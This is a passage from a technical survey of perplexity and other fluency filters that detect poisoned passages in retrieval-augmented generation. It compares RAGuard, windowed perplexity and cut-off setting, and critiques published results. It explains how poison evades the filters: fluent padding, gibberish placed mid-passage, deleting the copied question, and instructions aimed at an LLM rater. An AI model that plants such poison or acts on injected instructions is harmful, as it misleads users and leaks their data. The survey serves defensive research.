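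The numbers could have come about in at least two ways. The researchers may have taken probabilities from a language model that uses this encoding and named only the tokenizer, in which case the results are sound but hard to reproduce. Or they may have calculated a score from how often each token occurs. Such a score ignores word order, so it would be the same for a sentence and a shuffled version of it, and it would be much worse than real perplexity at catching gibberish made of common words. In that case, the three papers might understate what a perplexity filter can do. Their AUCs may still be roughly right, especially for poison written as ordinary prose, but the measurements need to be repeated with a named model.

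### Other fluency scores

Perplexity is one way to measure how natural a passage reads. Much of the work on alternatives comes from research on ranking attacks, in which an attacker edits a document to move it up the search results. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024), a survey of that research, lists both GPT-2 perplexity and spam detection as measures of naturalness.

Pseudo-perplexity uses a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. The program hides each token in turn, records its negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the model, and takes the exponential of the average. This picks up tokens that fit the text before them but not the text after, which helps detect optimised tokens in the middle of a sentence. If the tokenizer splits a rare name into pieces, however, the model can easily predict each hidden piece from the others,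 so the name looks more ordinary than it is. This reduces false positives on technical text but may also hide some odd words in poisoned passages.

An acceptability classifier judges whether text is grammatical. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (2023) tested one as a baseline filter, which discards any document that the classifier rates poorly. The classifier is a RoBERTa model trained on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A sentence can be grammatical even when its words are very unlikely together, as in "colourless green ideas sleep furiously". The classifier should therefore reject fewer documents for strange subjects or rare names than a perplexity filter does. But it was trained on single sentences, and tables and parts lists have no sentences to classify.

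Grammar checkers detect specific errors, such as subject-verb disagreement, so they can show an operator why a passage looks wrong. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) used the average number of errors Grammarly found per document, and *Order-Disorder* (2022) used three online checkers on the short texts its attack adds to passages. The number of errors grows with passage length, so a filter would need to count errors per hundred words. A company using an online checker would also have to send its private documents to another firm.

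A gibberish classifier is a small model trained on examples of normal text and nonsense. It can learn patterns that a single average hides, such as a burst of random words in an otherwise clean paragraph. How well it works depends on those examples. Random keystrokes and shuffled sentences are easy to generate, but neither looks much like HotFlip's mixture of topic words and word fragments.

Spam scores can catch repetitive passages that perplexity may rate as fluent. Zhong and colleagues' attempt to attack keyword search produced the word "what" repeated 50 times. After a few repetitions, a language model assigns high probability to the next "what", so most of the tokens have a low NLL and the passage may score as very fluent. A spam score that measures how heavily a passage repeats the words of a query would flag it. These scores require only word counts and the query, but *Defense of Adversarial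 Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* warns that detectors that use the query are more likely to discard relevant documents.

The last option is to ask a large language model to rate the passage. It can consider whether the sentences follow from each other and whether the passage answers anything, which is how GPT-4o-mini recognised nearly all of the embedding-space passages as useless. Model raters are less reliable against text that makes sense. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested a model rater and perplexity on 100 poisoned and 100 clean examples of written-out reasoning, of the kind developers use to train models. Neither method separated them, and a perplexity cut-off that caught 15% of the poisoned examples also flagged 18% of the clean ones. These weren't retrieval passages, but a rater faces much the same difficulty with LLM-written poison. A passage can also contain instructions aimed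 at the rater, which isn't a risk with a score calculated from probabilities.

### Computing cost

The table gives rough estimates of the computation and time needed to score one 100-token passage and the whole Natural Questions collection of about 2.7 million texts, assuming they are all that length. The estimates assume two arithmetic operations per parameter per token and a data-centre GPU that sustains 10^14 operations per second. Small models rarely use a GPU that efficiently, so their real times would be longer.

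| Score | One passage | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 25 billion operations | 11 minutes |
| Acceptability or gibberish classifier (125 million) | 25 billion operations | 11 minutes |
| Perplexity, Llama-2-7B | 1.4 trillion operations | 10 hours |
| Pseudo-perplexity (110 million) | 2.2 trillion operations | 16 hours |
| Rating by GPT-4o | $0.00085 | $2,300 |

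Pseudo-perplexity takes a lot of computation because the program runs the model once for every token, 100 times in this case. The GPT-4o figures assume 300 input tokens for the instructions and passage, and a ten-token reply. They use the prices implied by Wu and colleagues' bills, about $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

None of this computation is prohibitive if the operator scores each passage once, when it enters the collection, and stores the result. The operator can instead score only the passages the retriever fetches for each question. RAGuard does this with 15 passages per question, and Cheng and colleagues report only a slight increase in running time with GPT-2. With Llama-2-7B, 15 passages would take about 0.2 seconds under the same assumptions. Scoring at question time avoids processing passages that are never retrieved, but users have to wait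 for it, and a busy system may score a popular passage thousands of times.

### What the documentation must record

Someone who wants to reproduce a filter's scores needs every choice that changes the number. The table shows a minimal record with example entries.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scoring model | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, exact release, 32-bit precision |
| Tokenizer | The one supplied with the model |
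| Text preparation | Title and body joined, capitals and line breaks kept |
| Formula | Exponential of the average NLL, natural logarithms |
| Divisor | Number of scored tokens, leaving out padding |
| First token | Skipped, no start marker |
| Long passages | Every chunk that the system indexes, maximum 512 tokens |
| Cut-off | The number, the percentile, and the clean sample that gave it |

Contriever's tokenizer converts all text to lower case, so passages optimised for it contain no capitals. GPT-2 distinguishes capitals and assigns lower probability to uncapitalised names, so capitalisation alone may account for some of the difference in scores between poisoned and clean text. A fair test would convert both to lower case or restore the capitals in the poisoned passages.

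The record should also include a few sample passages with their exact scores: a short one, a very long one, one with part numbers and one of gibberish. Anyone who installs the filter can score these first. If their scores differ from the recorded ones, the published cut-off won't work on their system.

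## Scoring whole passages, windows or halves

A filter that gives each passage a single perplexity score can miss a short stretch of gibberish, because the fluent tokens around it bring the average down. Suppose a passage has 100 fluent tokens with an NLL of 3 each and 20 gibberish tokens with an NLL of 9 each. The average NLL over all 120 tokens is 4, which gives a perplexity of about 55. That is higher than the 20 the fluent part would score alone, but plenty of harmless documents also score 55. If the filter scored the 20 gibberish tokens on their own, their average of 9 would give a perplexity of about 8,100.

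The scoring model already calculates an NLL for every token, so averaging over parts of a passage takes almost no extra computation. However, checking several scores per passage gives the filter more chances to flag a clean passage by mistake.

### How much fluent text hides the gibberish

In this example, the average is 3 plus six times the gibberish's share of the tokens. The attacker needs only 55 fluent tokens to get the 20 gibberish tokens past a perplexity cut-off of 100. With 1,180 fluent tokens, the passage would have a perplexity of 22, barely more than ordinary prose.

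Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured this effect on a collection of medical texts. They generated poison from PoisonedRAG's template, and GPT-2 assigned most of it a low probability. They padded each poison passage to a normal length for the collection, either with sentences from clean passages or with the same words in random order. The table gives the share of poison that two filters missed. The second, Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard, scores the two halves of a passage separately.

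| Padding | Whole-passage perplexity | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Clean sentences | 36.1% | 51.9% |
| The same words, shuffled | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Padding helps the attacker only if it is fluent, because shuffled words raise the average negative log-likelihood. RAGuard missed more poisoned passages than whole-passage perplexity did, even though it also flagged far more clean text (10.3% compared with 0.3%). Padding reduced retrieval fairly little, since the retriever still fetched 84% of the passages padded with clean sentences.

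Attackers can also insert a few tokens into a long existing document. *Someone Hid It* (2026) proposes such an attack and reports that the insertions raised every document's perplexity, but that most edited documents still scored below the 100 highest in collections of about 50,000. Those 100 are only 0.2% of a collection, so a filter that removed more documents might have caught more of the edited ones.

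### Windowed perplexity

Windowed perplexity comes from work on chatbot prompts. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) wanted to detect harmful requests followed by 20 tokens optimised to stop the chatbot from refusing. The attack chose these tokens using gradients, much as HotFlip does. The researchers split each prompt into consecutive 10-token windows and flagged the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeded the cut-off.

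A filter can also slide the window forward one token at a time. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026), which uses the method to find unnatural breaks in speech, gives the formula for a window of δ tokens in a text of T tokens:

$$\text{NLL}_{\text{windowed}} = \max_{1 \le i \le T-\delta+1} \; \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{t=i}^{i+\delta-1} -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

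The scoring model still predicts each token from everything before it, and the window only determines which NLLs to average. Splitting the text first and scoring each window as a separate text usually gives higher values, because the first tokens in each window have no context.

Sliding also avoids splitting the gibberish between windows. If two consecutive 20-token windows each contain half of our 20 gibberish tokens, the average negative log-likelihood per token in each is 6. That gives a perplexity of about 400, far below the 8,100 of a window containing only gibberish. Consecutive 10-token windows avoid this problem because at least one falls entirely inside the gibberish.

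Whole-prompt and windowed filters both caught at least 99% of the original attacks in Jain and colleagues' tests. The harmful requests were too short to dilute the perplexity of the optimised tokens much. The windowed filter did better when the attacks were also optimised for low perplexity. At the highest weight on low perplexity that still left the attack any use, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter and about 20% passed the windowed one.

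The best window length depends on the attack. In our example, a 20-token window containing five gibberish tokens and 15 fluent ones has a perplexity of only 90, so long windows again dilute short runs of gibberish. Jain and colleagues tested optimised strings of 20, 10 and 5 tokens and found that 10-token windows worked best on average. The 10-token strings made chatbots comply most often. Of these strings, 32% passed the 10-token window filter, compared with 17% of the 20-token strings and 27% of the 5-token ones.

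### Why windows flag more clean text

A windowed filter flags a passage if any window exceeds the cut-off, so longer passages are more likely to be flagged. If each window of a clean passage has a 1% chance of exceeding the cut-off, independently of the others, a passage with six windows has a 5.9% chance of being flagged and one with 60 windows has a 45% chance. In practice, the risk grows more slowly with length because neighbouring windows tend to be alike.

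Short windows also give noisier averages, as short passages do, so a single list of drug names can get an otherwise ordinary article flagged.

Jain and colleagues tested both filters on ordinary instructions with five scoring models. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of the instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%. With one model, Guanaco, using windows raised the rate from 5.7% to 16.2%, but with two others it lowered the rate slightly. The rate can fall because each filter's cut-off was the highest score among a set of short harmful requests, so one unusual stretch of text in those requests can make the windowed cut-off very lenient.

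Emails are closer to retrieved passages than chatbot prompts are. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity on emails containing hidden instructions to leak a user's private data. A 20-token window gave the best trade-off, catching 81.0% of the unreadable attacks without flagging any normal emails, and 90.5% when it flagged 1% of normal emails. Scoring whole emails caught between 68% and 90% at similar false positive rates, depending on the model under attack. The researchers don't say which model the window figures refer to, so it isn't clear how much the windows helped. Perplexity worked poorly against readable attacks, and they warn that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause false positives.

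Scoring a passage by its highest-perplexity window can hide an attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured perplexity in 10-token sliding windows on 21 texts before and after BEAST, an attack that picks tokens that are likely under a language model. The attack raised the average perplexity in nine texts but raised the maximum in only two. Ordinary text already contains some improbable stretches, and the tokens from a mild attack may be less improbable than the worst of these. Both measures varied so much between texts that any fixed cut-off would have led to many errors.

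A windowed filter may also correctly flag a text because of words outside the planted stretch. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) compares windows with a method that looks for the point where the scoring model's uncertainty shifts. With that method, 79.6% of alarms fell entirely inside the planted stretch, compared with 17.0% to 46.3% for windows of various lengths. Some of the difference comes from windows that straddled the boundary. This imprecision matters little to an operator who removes the whole passage, but it makes windows a poor guide for cutting out only the planted text.

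### How RAGuard uses the two halves

RAGuard, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the 2025 IEEE International Conference on Big Data, uses just two large parts. It works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 passages at random from the collection and calculate the scores in steps 3 to 5 for each, to learn what is normal.
2. Fetch 15 passages for the question instead of the usual five, so that more clean ones are available.
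3. Split each fetched passage in two, roughly at the middle or at a punctuation mark. Calculate the average NLL of each half and subtract the second from the first. Flag the passage if the difference is in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample.
4. Take the higher of the two averages, and flag the passage if it is in the highest 2.5%.
5. Calculate the passage's similarity to the question, and flag the passage if this is in the highest 2.5%.
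6. Remove every passage that failed any test and give the answering model the five best matches among the rest. If nothing is left, fetch more passages.

The difference test is meant for passages with gibberish in one half and prose in the other. If both halves are gibberish, the difference may be small, and the maximum test covers this case. The similarity test is for fluent passages whose wording closely follows the question.

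Suppose our 120-token passage starts with its 20 gibberish tokens. The first half averages 5 and the second 3. The difference of 2 means that the first half's perplexity is 7.4 times the second's. The maximum of 5 corresponds to a perplexity of 148, which stands out more than the 55 for the whole passage. But if the attacker puts the gibberish in the middle, both halves average 4, so the difference is zero and the maximum is the same as for the whole passage. PoisonedRAG's white-box passages put the gibberish first, which makes them easier for RAGuard to detect.

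The difference test may also flag some passages simply because they are short. Kumar and Sahaym report a median of 36 words for PoisonedRAG's passages on Natural Questions and 81 for the clean ones. Suppose each half of a poisoned passage has 25 tokens, each half of a clean one has 50, and token NLLs are independent with a standard deviation of 3. A cut-off that flags 5% of the clean passages would then flag about 17% of the poisoned ones, even if the tokens in both were equally fluent. It would also flag short clean passages more often than long ones.

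### Results under PoisonedRAG

Cheng and colleagues compared RAGuard with whole-passage and windowed perplexity. They used GPT-2 and five poison passages per question, and say they focused on white-box attacks. The table gives their results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions.

| Filter | Poison missed | Clean text flagged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-passage perplexity | 40.7% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
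| Windowed perplexity | 29.2% | 20.4% | 80.7% |
| RAGuard | 3.8% | 2.8% | 99.9% |

If the reported results are taken at face value, RAGuard is far better than either baseline. Cheng and colleagues don't state the baselines' cut-offs or the window length, but changing the cut-offs alone wouldn't make the baselines match RAGuard. They would need more lenient cut-offs to flag as little clean text as RAGuard does, and they would then miss at least as much poisoned text as they do now.

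The 69.7% is hard to believe, though. Whole-passage perplexity flagged 19.7% of the clean text without any attack, and planting poison doesn't change a clean passage's perplexity. Poison can raise the rate by pushing unflagged clean passages out of the results, but if the filter scored 15 passages both times with the same cut-off, and poison replaced five of them, the rate could rise to at most about 30%. If the filter scored only the top five, PoisonedRAG would have left very few clean passages to measure. A typing error is unlikely, because the rate also rose sharply under PoisonedRAG on the other collections.

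The tables also include a "detection accuracy", which Cheng and colleagues define as the share of all passages that the filter classified correctly. But in nearly every row it is exactly one minus the miss rate, so it ignores false positives. For whole-passage perplexity on Natural Questions, the reported figure is 59.3%. If each question had five poison and ten clean passages, the true figure would be about 40%, and the reported one would overstate the baseline's accuracy.

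The share of correct answers that Cheng and colleagues report is probably too high as well. Using GPT-3.5, they report 100% without an attack for all three filters. But a RAG system makes mistakes even without poison or a filter removing useful passages. For example, Zou and colleagues' system answered 70% of Natural Questions correctly with PaLM 2. Cheng and colleagues may have counted any answer other than the attacker's as correct.

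### What each test contributes

Cheng and colleagues also ran RAGuard with some of its tests removed. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned text missed, then the share of clean text flagged.

| Tests used | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference and maximum | 10.7% / 4.3% | 35.0% / 2.5% | 29.5% / 4.6% |
| Similarity only | 30.5% / 4.7% | 79.8% / 13.5% | 50.2% / 11.7% |
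| Difference and similarity | 7.3% / 40.0% | 5.9% / 46.0% | 6.8% / 43.1% |
| Maximum and similarity | 5.5% / 14.3% | 8.0% / 17.4% | 7.5% / 16.3% |
| Whole-passage perplexity and similarity | 19.0% / 13.3% | 42.4% / 13.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |
| All three | 3.8% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 3.9% | 5.9% / 9.9% |

The first row is the best measure of how well scoring the halves works on its own. It caught most of the poisoned passages in Natural Questions but missed about a third of those in the other two collections, so RAGuard's headline results depend heavily on the similarity test.

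These figures can't all come from the rule as described, however. RAGuard flags a passage that fails any test, so adding a test can't reduce the number it flags. Yet the difference and similarity tests together flagged 40.0% of the clean text on Natural Questions, and adding the maximum test reduced this to 2.8%.

The miss rates on MS MARCO conflict too. The two halves tests caught 65.0% of the poison and the similarity test caught 20.2%. Even if they never caught the same passage, together they would catch 85.2% and miss 14.8%, but the reported miss rate is 7.6%. Either the variants used different cut-offs or the full method combines its tests in some other way.

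A similarity cut-off based on random passages would also reject nearly every fetched passage, clean or poisoned. About 67,000 texts in the Natural Questions collection are in the top 2.5% for similarity to any given question, and the retriever fetches only the 15 most similar.

Kumar and Sahaym avoided this when they rebuilt RAGuard by setting the cut-offs on clean passages that the retriever had fetched. They found no released code, so their version is an interpretation. They tested it on the fluent black-box passages that Zou and colleagues released, using 40 questions and a collection of about 24,000 documents. Their version missed 19.1% of the poisoned passages and flagged 6.5% of the clean text. When they deleted the copied question from the start of each poisoned passage, the miss rate rose to 76.3%, and the retriever still fetched 93% of the passages. Much of RAGuard's success against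 PoisonedRAG may therefore come from detecting the copied question. In a collection of millions of documents, the retriever would probably fetch a smaller share of the poisoned passages once the question was deleted.

### Poison rewritten by GPT-4 and by people

Cheng and colleagues tested two attacks meant to get past RAGuard. In the first, GPT-4 wrote the poisoned passages, and RAGuard missed 4.8% of them on Natural Questions, 6.7% on MS MARCO and 6.2% on HotpotQA. In the second, people rewrote the poisoned passages to look like clean text, and RAGuard missed only 1.7%, 0.8% and 2.3% on the same datasets.

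The first attack is described as paraphrasing, but its prompt gives GPT-4 only a question and the answer the attacker wants, with no passage to paraphrase. The output is therefore ordinary LLM-written poison, much like the answer part of a PoisonedRAG passage. Neither attack adjusted its text to get past RAGuard's scores, for example by making the two halves equally fluent.

The results for human rewriting are odd. If people made the passages more natural, the halves tests should have caught fewer of them, and the filter would have had to rely mostly on the similarity test. That test alone missed 79.8% of the original poisoned passages on MS MARCO, yet the full filter missed less than 1% of the rewritten ones. The rewriting may have made the passages unusual in some other way, such as their length. Some of the rewritten passages may also have been weak attacks, since Cheng and colleagues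 don't report how well they worked on a system without a filter. Kumar and Sahaym's simple deletion weakened RAGuard much more, and it is the better evidence of what an informed attacker could do.

### The accuracy theorem

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theorem that guarantees a minimum share of correct answers. It assumes that the answering model is right whenever more than half of its k passages are clean. Let p be the poison's share of the collection multiplied by the miss rates of the three tests. If p is below one half, the theorem states that

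$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2 p$$

Multiplying the three tests' miss rates is valid only if the tests make their errors independently. Two tests that each miss 20% of the poisoned passages will both miss 4% of them if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. RAGuard's difference and maximum tests use the same two numbers, so their errors are very unlikely to be independent.

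The theorem also contains an algebraic mistake. Its proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count is likely to exceed its average. Substituting the proof's quantities into the bound gives c = (1/2 − p)²/(3p), but the theorem multiplies by p instead of dividing by it. The published guarantee therefore shrinks towards zero as less poison survives. The corrected expression isn't safe either, because this form of the bound is valid only when p is at least one quarter.

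For five passages, the exact probability is easy to calculate under the proof's other assumptions.

| Surviving share p | Published guarantee | Exact probability of a clean majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.04% | Over 99.99% |

The published guarantee for five passages never exceeds 3%, whatever the value of p.

The exact figures are no more useful, because the proof also treats the fetched passages as a random draw from the collection. With 500 poison passages among 2.7 million texts, a random draw of 15 would contain 0.003 poison passages on average. But attackers write poison to be retrieved, and in practice the retriever fetches most or all of the five poison passages planted for each question. If the draw were random, even a system without a filter would almost always fetch a majority of clean passages, but in Cheng and colleagues'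 test the undefended system answered no questions correctly.

A clean majority doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since one poisoned passage among five steered 48% of answers in Zou and colleagues' black-box test. RAGuard misses 3.8% of the 500 planted passages, or about 19. If these are spread at random over the 100 questions, about 18% of questions keep at least one, and the black-box rates imply that about 9% of answers would still be wrong. If the missed passages all belong to the same few questions, about 4% of answers would be wrong. Both estimates assume that GPT-3.5 is as easily misled as PaLM 2 was, but they are probably more realistic than the reported 0.1%.

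## Setting the cut-off

RAGuard sets its cut-offs using the scores of passages in the collection it protects. Other filters use cut-offs based on someone else's data. For example, *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) tests a plain GPT-2 perplexity filter with a cut-off of 200, because the HotFlip passages in an earlier study of MS MARCO all scored above 1,000. A cut-off of 200 should catch passages like those, but an operator can't infer from it how many clean passages in their own collection also score above 200.

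The alternative is to start from clean text. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) proposed this for detecting planted instructions, after finding that earlier work on perplexity filters had no principled way to choose a cut-off. For a retrieval system, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of passages from the collection.
2. Score them with the same model and settings that the filter will use.
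3. Choose a tolerated false positive rate.
4. Sort the scores and read off the matching percentile. For a rate of 2.5%, this is the 97.5th.
5. Run the filter on other passages, ones that real questions fetched, and count how many it flags.

Step 4 has an exact version, which Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, use for detecting outliers of any kind. For a new passage with score s and a sample of n clean scores, they calculate

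$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

and flag the passage if this is no more than the tolerated rate. With 1,000 sample passages and a rate of 2.5%, the filter flags a new passage if at most 24 of the sample score as high. The added 1 keeps the average false positive rate at or below the chosen one. It hardly matters at 2.5%, but at 0.1% an operator who leaves it out and lets one sample passage exceed the cut-off will flag about 0.2% of clean text, twice the intended rate.

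### How many flags are right

Poison is very rare in a large collection, so a rate of 2.5% is less strict than it sounds. Suppose an attacker plants 500 passages among the 2,681,468 texts of the Natural Questions collection, and a filter that scores the whole collection catches all 500.

| False positive rate | Clean passages flagged | Share of flags that are poison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 67,037 | 0.7% |
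| 1% | 26,815 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 2,681 | 15.7% |
| 0.01% | 268 | 65.1% |

For half of the flags to be right, the filter could flag only one clean passage in about 5,400.

The base-rate fallacy is the failure to account for how rare attacks are. Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that security researchers still have no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. Even a detector with a good AUC can raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUC of 0.879, using a cut-off meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, the detector raised 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of difficult harmless ones, so the share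 of correct alerts depended heavily on which harmless runs were in the test.

When the filter scores only the passages fetched for a question, a much larger share of its flags are correct, provided an attacker has targeted that question. If five of 15 fetched passages are poison, a filter with a false-positive rate of 2.5% wrongly flags 0.25 clean passages on average, and about 95% of its flags are correct. But if a system answers 10,000 questions a day and only ten are targets, the filter flags 50 poison passages and about 3,750 clean ones, so only 1.3% of its flags are correct.

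Those errors do less harm than deletions from the collection, because the system can usually answer from the passages that remain. But if only one passage contains the answer, the filter will remove that passage 2.5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that most of their test questions had at most five relevant clean texts.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) accepts a far higher rate for a filter that runs at question time and removes passages that draw an unusual amount of the answering model's attention. Its false positive rate averages 24% when no poison is present. The rationale is that losing a few clean passages is less harmful than keeping one poisoned passage, and accuracy on clean passages fell by only 4 to 6%. The same rate would be far too high for a filter that deletes text from the collection, since it would remove about 640,000 passages from Natural Questions.

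### How far a sampled percentile can be out

A 97.5th percentile from 1,000 passages rests on the 25 that score highest, and a different random sample would contain a different 25. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the promised rate holds on average over many samples, while the cut-off from any one sample gives a rate somewhat above or below it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the size of this error. If no two passages have the same score, the true false positive rate follows a Beta distribution, whose mean is the tolerated rate α and whose variance is

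$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}$$

With α = 0.025 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.49 percentage points, so the true rate will usually be within about one percentage point of 2.5%. The table gives the range that contains the true rate 95% of the time.

| Sample size | Tolerated rate | Sample passages that set the cut-off | True rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
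| 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 250 | 2.2% to 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

How precisely a sample of clean passages estimates the false-positive rate depends much more on the number of passages beyond the cut-off than on the sample's total size. With 25 passages beyond the cut-off, the standard deviation is about a fifth of the rate, and with 100 it is about a tenth. A 0.1% cut-off set from 1,000 passages is the highest score in the sample, and on the Natural Questions collection it could flag between about 70 and 9,900 clean passages.

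Researchers often set the cut-off from small samples. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) sets a perplexity cut-off from 100 clean texts with a false-positive limit such as 1%, so one or two unusual texts determine it. With fewer than 99 clean texts, the exact rule can't flag anything at 1%, because the smallest p-value it can give is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean texts. Bashari and colleagues detected no outliers for this reason when they used a clean reference set of at most 50 images.

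An operator has little reason to stop at 1,000 passages. By the earlier estimates of computing time, GPT-2 could score 100,000 short passages in under half a minute. Scoring the whole collection removes the sampling error, but it doesn't help if the text is of the wrong kind.

### Random passages and fetched passages

Users never see most of a large collection, and the passages that questions retrieve may differ in perplexity from a random sample. One reason is that retrievers can favor text with lower perplexity. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite documents with varying randomness in word choice, which changed their perplexity but kept nearly the same meaning. Dense retrievers tended to give the lower-perplexity versions higher relevance scores. To separate this effect from small changes in meaning, they ran a regression for six retrievers on three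 datasets. Lower perplexity was associated with higher relevance scores in 16 of the 18 cases, and the effect was statistically significant in ten.

Retrieved passages may therefore be slightly more fluent than random ones, so a cut-off set from a random sample may flag fewer of them than intended. But the effect is weak, and for Contriever it was significant on only one dataset. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity with BERT, so the result may differ for GPT-2.

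The filter's flag rate on the passages people retrieve probably matters more than its rate across the whole collection. Suppose parts lists make up 10% of a company's collection, and the filter flags 15% of them but only 1.1% of everything else. It then flags 2.5% of the collection overall. But if the main users are maintenance engineers and half of the passages they fetch are parts lists, it will flag about 8% of what they need.

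Testing on more passages from the same random sample won't reveal this. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar problem with classifiers trained to detect planted instructions. A classifier that did almost perfectly on held-out examples from its own dataset still flagged about a third of harmless prompts on security subjects from public sources. The cut-offs, chosen to best balance errors on labelled attacks and harmless prompts, were also unstable. For one type of classifier, five training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.904 on a scale of 0 to 1.

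For the check in step 5, the operator can take 1,000 past questions and pick one fetched passage at random for each, since passages fetched for the same question tend to be alike. At a rate of 2.5%, the filter should flag about 25 passages. Both the cut-off and the check have sampling error, so any count from about 11 to 39 is consistent with the intended rate. If the filter flags 60, the fetched passages differ from those used to set the cut-off, and the operator should set a new cut-off from fetched passages and check it on another set.

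### Poison in the sample

Cheng and colleagues draw RAGuard's sample from the collection as it stands, including any poison. With 500 poison passages in the Natural Questions collection, a random sample of 1,000 has a 17% chance of containing at least one. One poison passage hardly affects a 2.5% cut-off, because it would be only one of the 25 highest scores. It could ruin a 0.1% cut-off, which depends on the single highest score. If that score came from a gibberish passage with a perplexity of 5,000, the filter would pass everything below 5,000.

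A sample of fetched passages can contain much more poison, since attackers write poison to be fetched. If one logged question in 20 is a target, and five of the 15 passages fetched for it are poison, then about 17 passages in a sample of 1,000 are poison. If they all score higher than the clean text, only eight of the top 25 passages are clean. The filter would then flag about 0.8% of clean passages instead of 2.5%, and mixed passages would get through more easily.

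Bashari and colleagues measured the same effect on six sets of images, with outliers in place of poison and a tolerated rate of 1%. They compared leaving the outliers in, removing the highest-scoring images without checking them, and having someone label the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the real outliers. The last column shows how many times more outliers would have been detected with a perfectly clean sample than with the contaminated one.

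| Outliers in the sample | False positives, left in | False positives, top scores removed unseen | False positives, top 50 labelled | Detection with a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 2.0 times |

Removing the highest-scoring items without inspecting them also discards unusual clean items, which makes the cut-off too strict. Labelling 50 items worked nearly as well as using a perfectly clean sample, except at the highest level of contamination. For a perplexity filter, this means reading the 50 passages with the highest perplexity. A reader can easily tell HotFlip's output from an unusual clean passage, such as a parts list.

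Fluent poison wouldn't be among those 50. It would add low scores to the sample, which would lower the cut-off slightly rather than raise it. If 5% of the sample were fluent poison, a cut-off meant to flag 2.5% of clean text would flag 2.6%.

### The error budget of several tests

RAGuard flags a passage that fails any of its tests, so their false positives add up. The difference test has two tails, and the maximum and similarity tests have one each. At 2.5% per tail, the four tails could together flag up to 10% of clean passages, or 9.6% if the errors were independent. The total can't be less than 5% for passages like those in the sample, because no passage can be in both tails of the difference test. With two tails, setting the level at 2.5% leaves 5% of clean texts outside the normal range of differences, not at most 2.5% as Cheng and colleagues say.

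RAGuard's false positive rate ranges from 1.9% to 9.9% in the main results. Without any attack, it was below 5% on four of the five collections, which would be impossible if fetched passages scored like the random sample. The fetched passages may have been more uniform than the sample, or the tests may not have worked as described. The conflicting results for RAGuard's separate tests also suggest the latter.

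*LLMail-Inject* (2025), which reports on a public contest in attacking an email assistant, gives a clearer measurement. The organisers measured false positives by running four of their detectors on 1,000 real emails from Enron. Individually, the detectors flagged 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7% of the emails. At least one detector flagged 10% of them. Independent errors would have given 14%, so the detectors often flagged the same emails.

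The simplest way to keep the filter within a limit on flagged passages is to divide that limit equally among the tails. If four tails may flag 2.5% of passages in total, each gets 0.625%. That is only about six passages per tail in a sample of 1,000, so the sample also needs to be larger. When the tests overlap, this method flags fewer passages than the limit allows. An operator can instead record the most extreme percentile that each sample passage reaches on any test, then set one cut-off on that number so that the whole filter flags 2.5% of a second sample.

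### Starting from the poison

Some researchers instead measure how much clean text a filter must discard to remove most of the poison. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) did this in *Humpty Dumpty*, a study of poisoned training text from before RAG was common. They attacked word embeddings, which are vectors that represent word meanings and come from counting which words appear near each other. By adding short word sequences to a collection of tweets, they could make an invented word a close neighbour of a common word of their choice.

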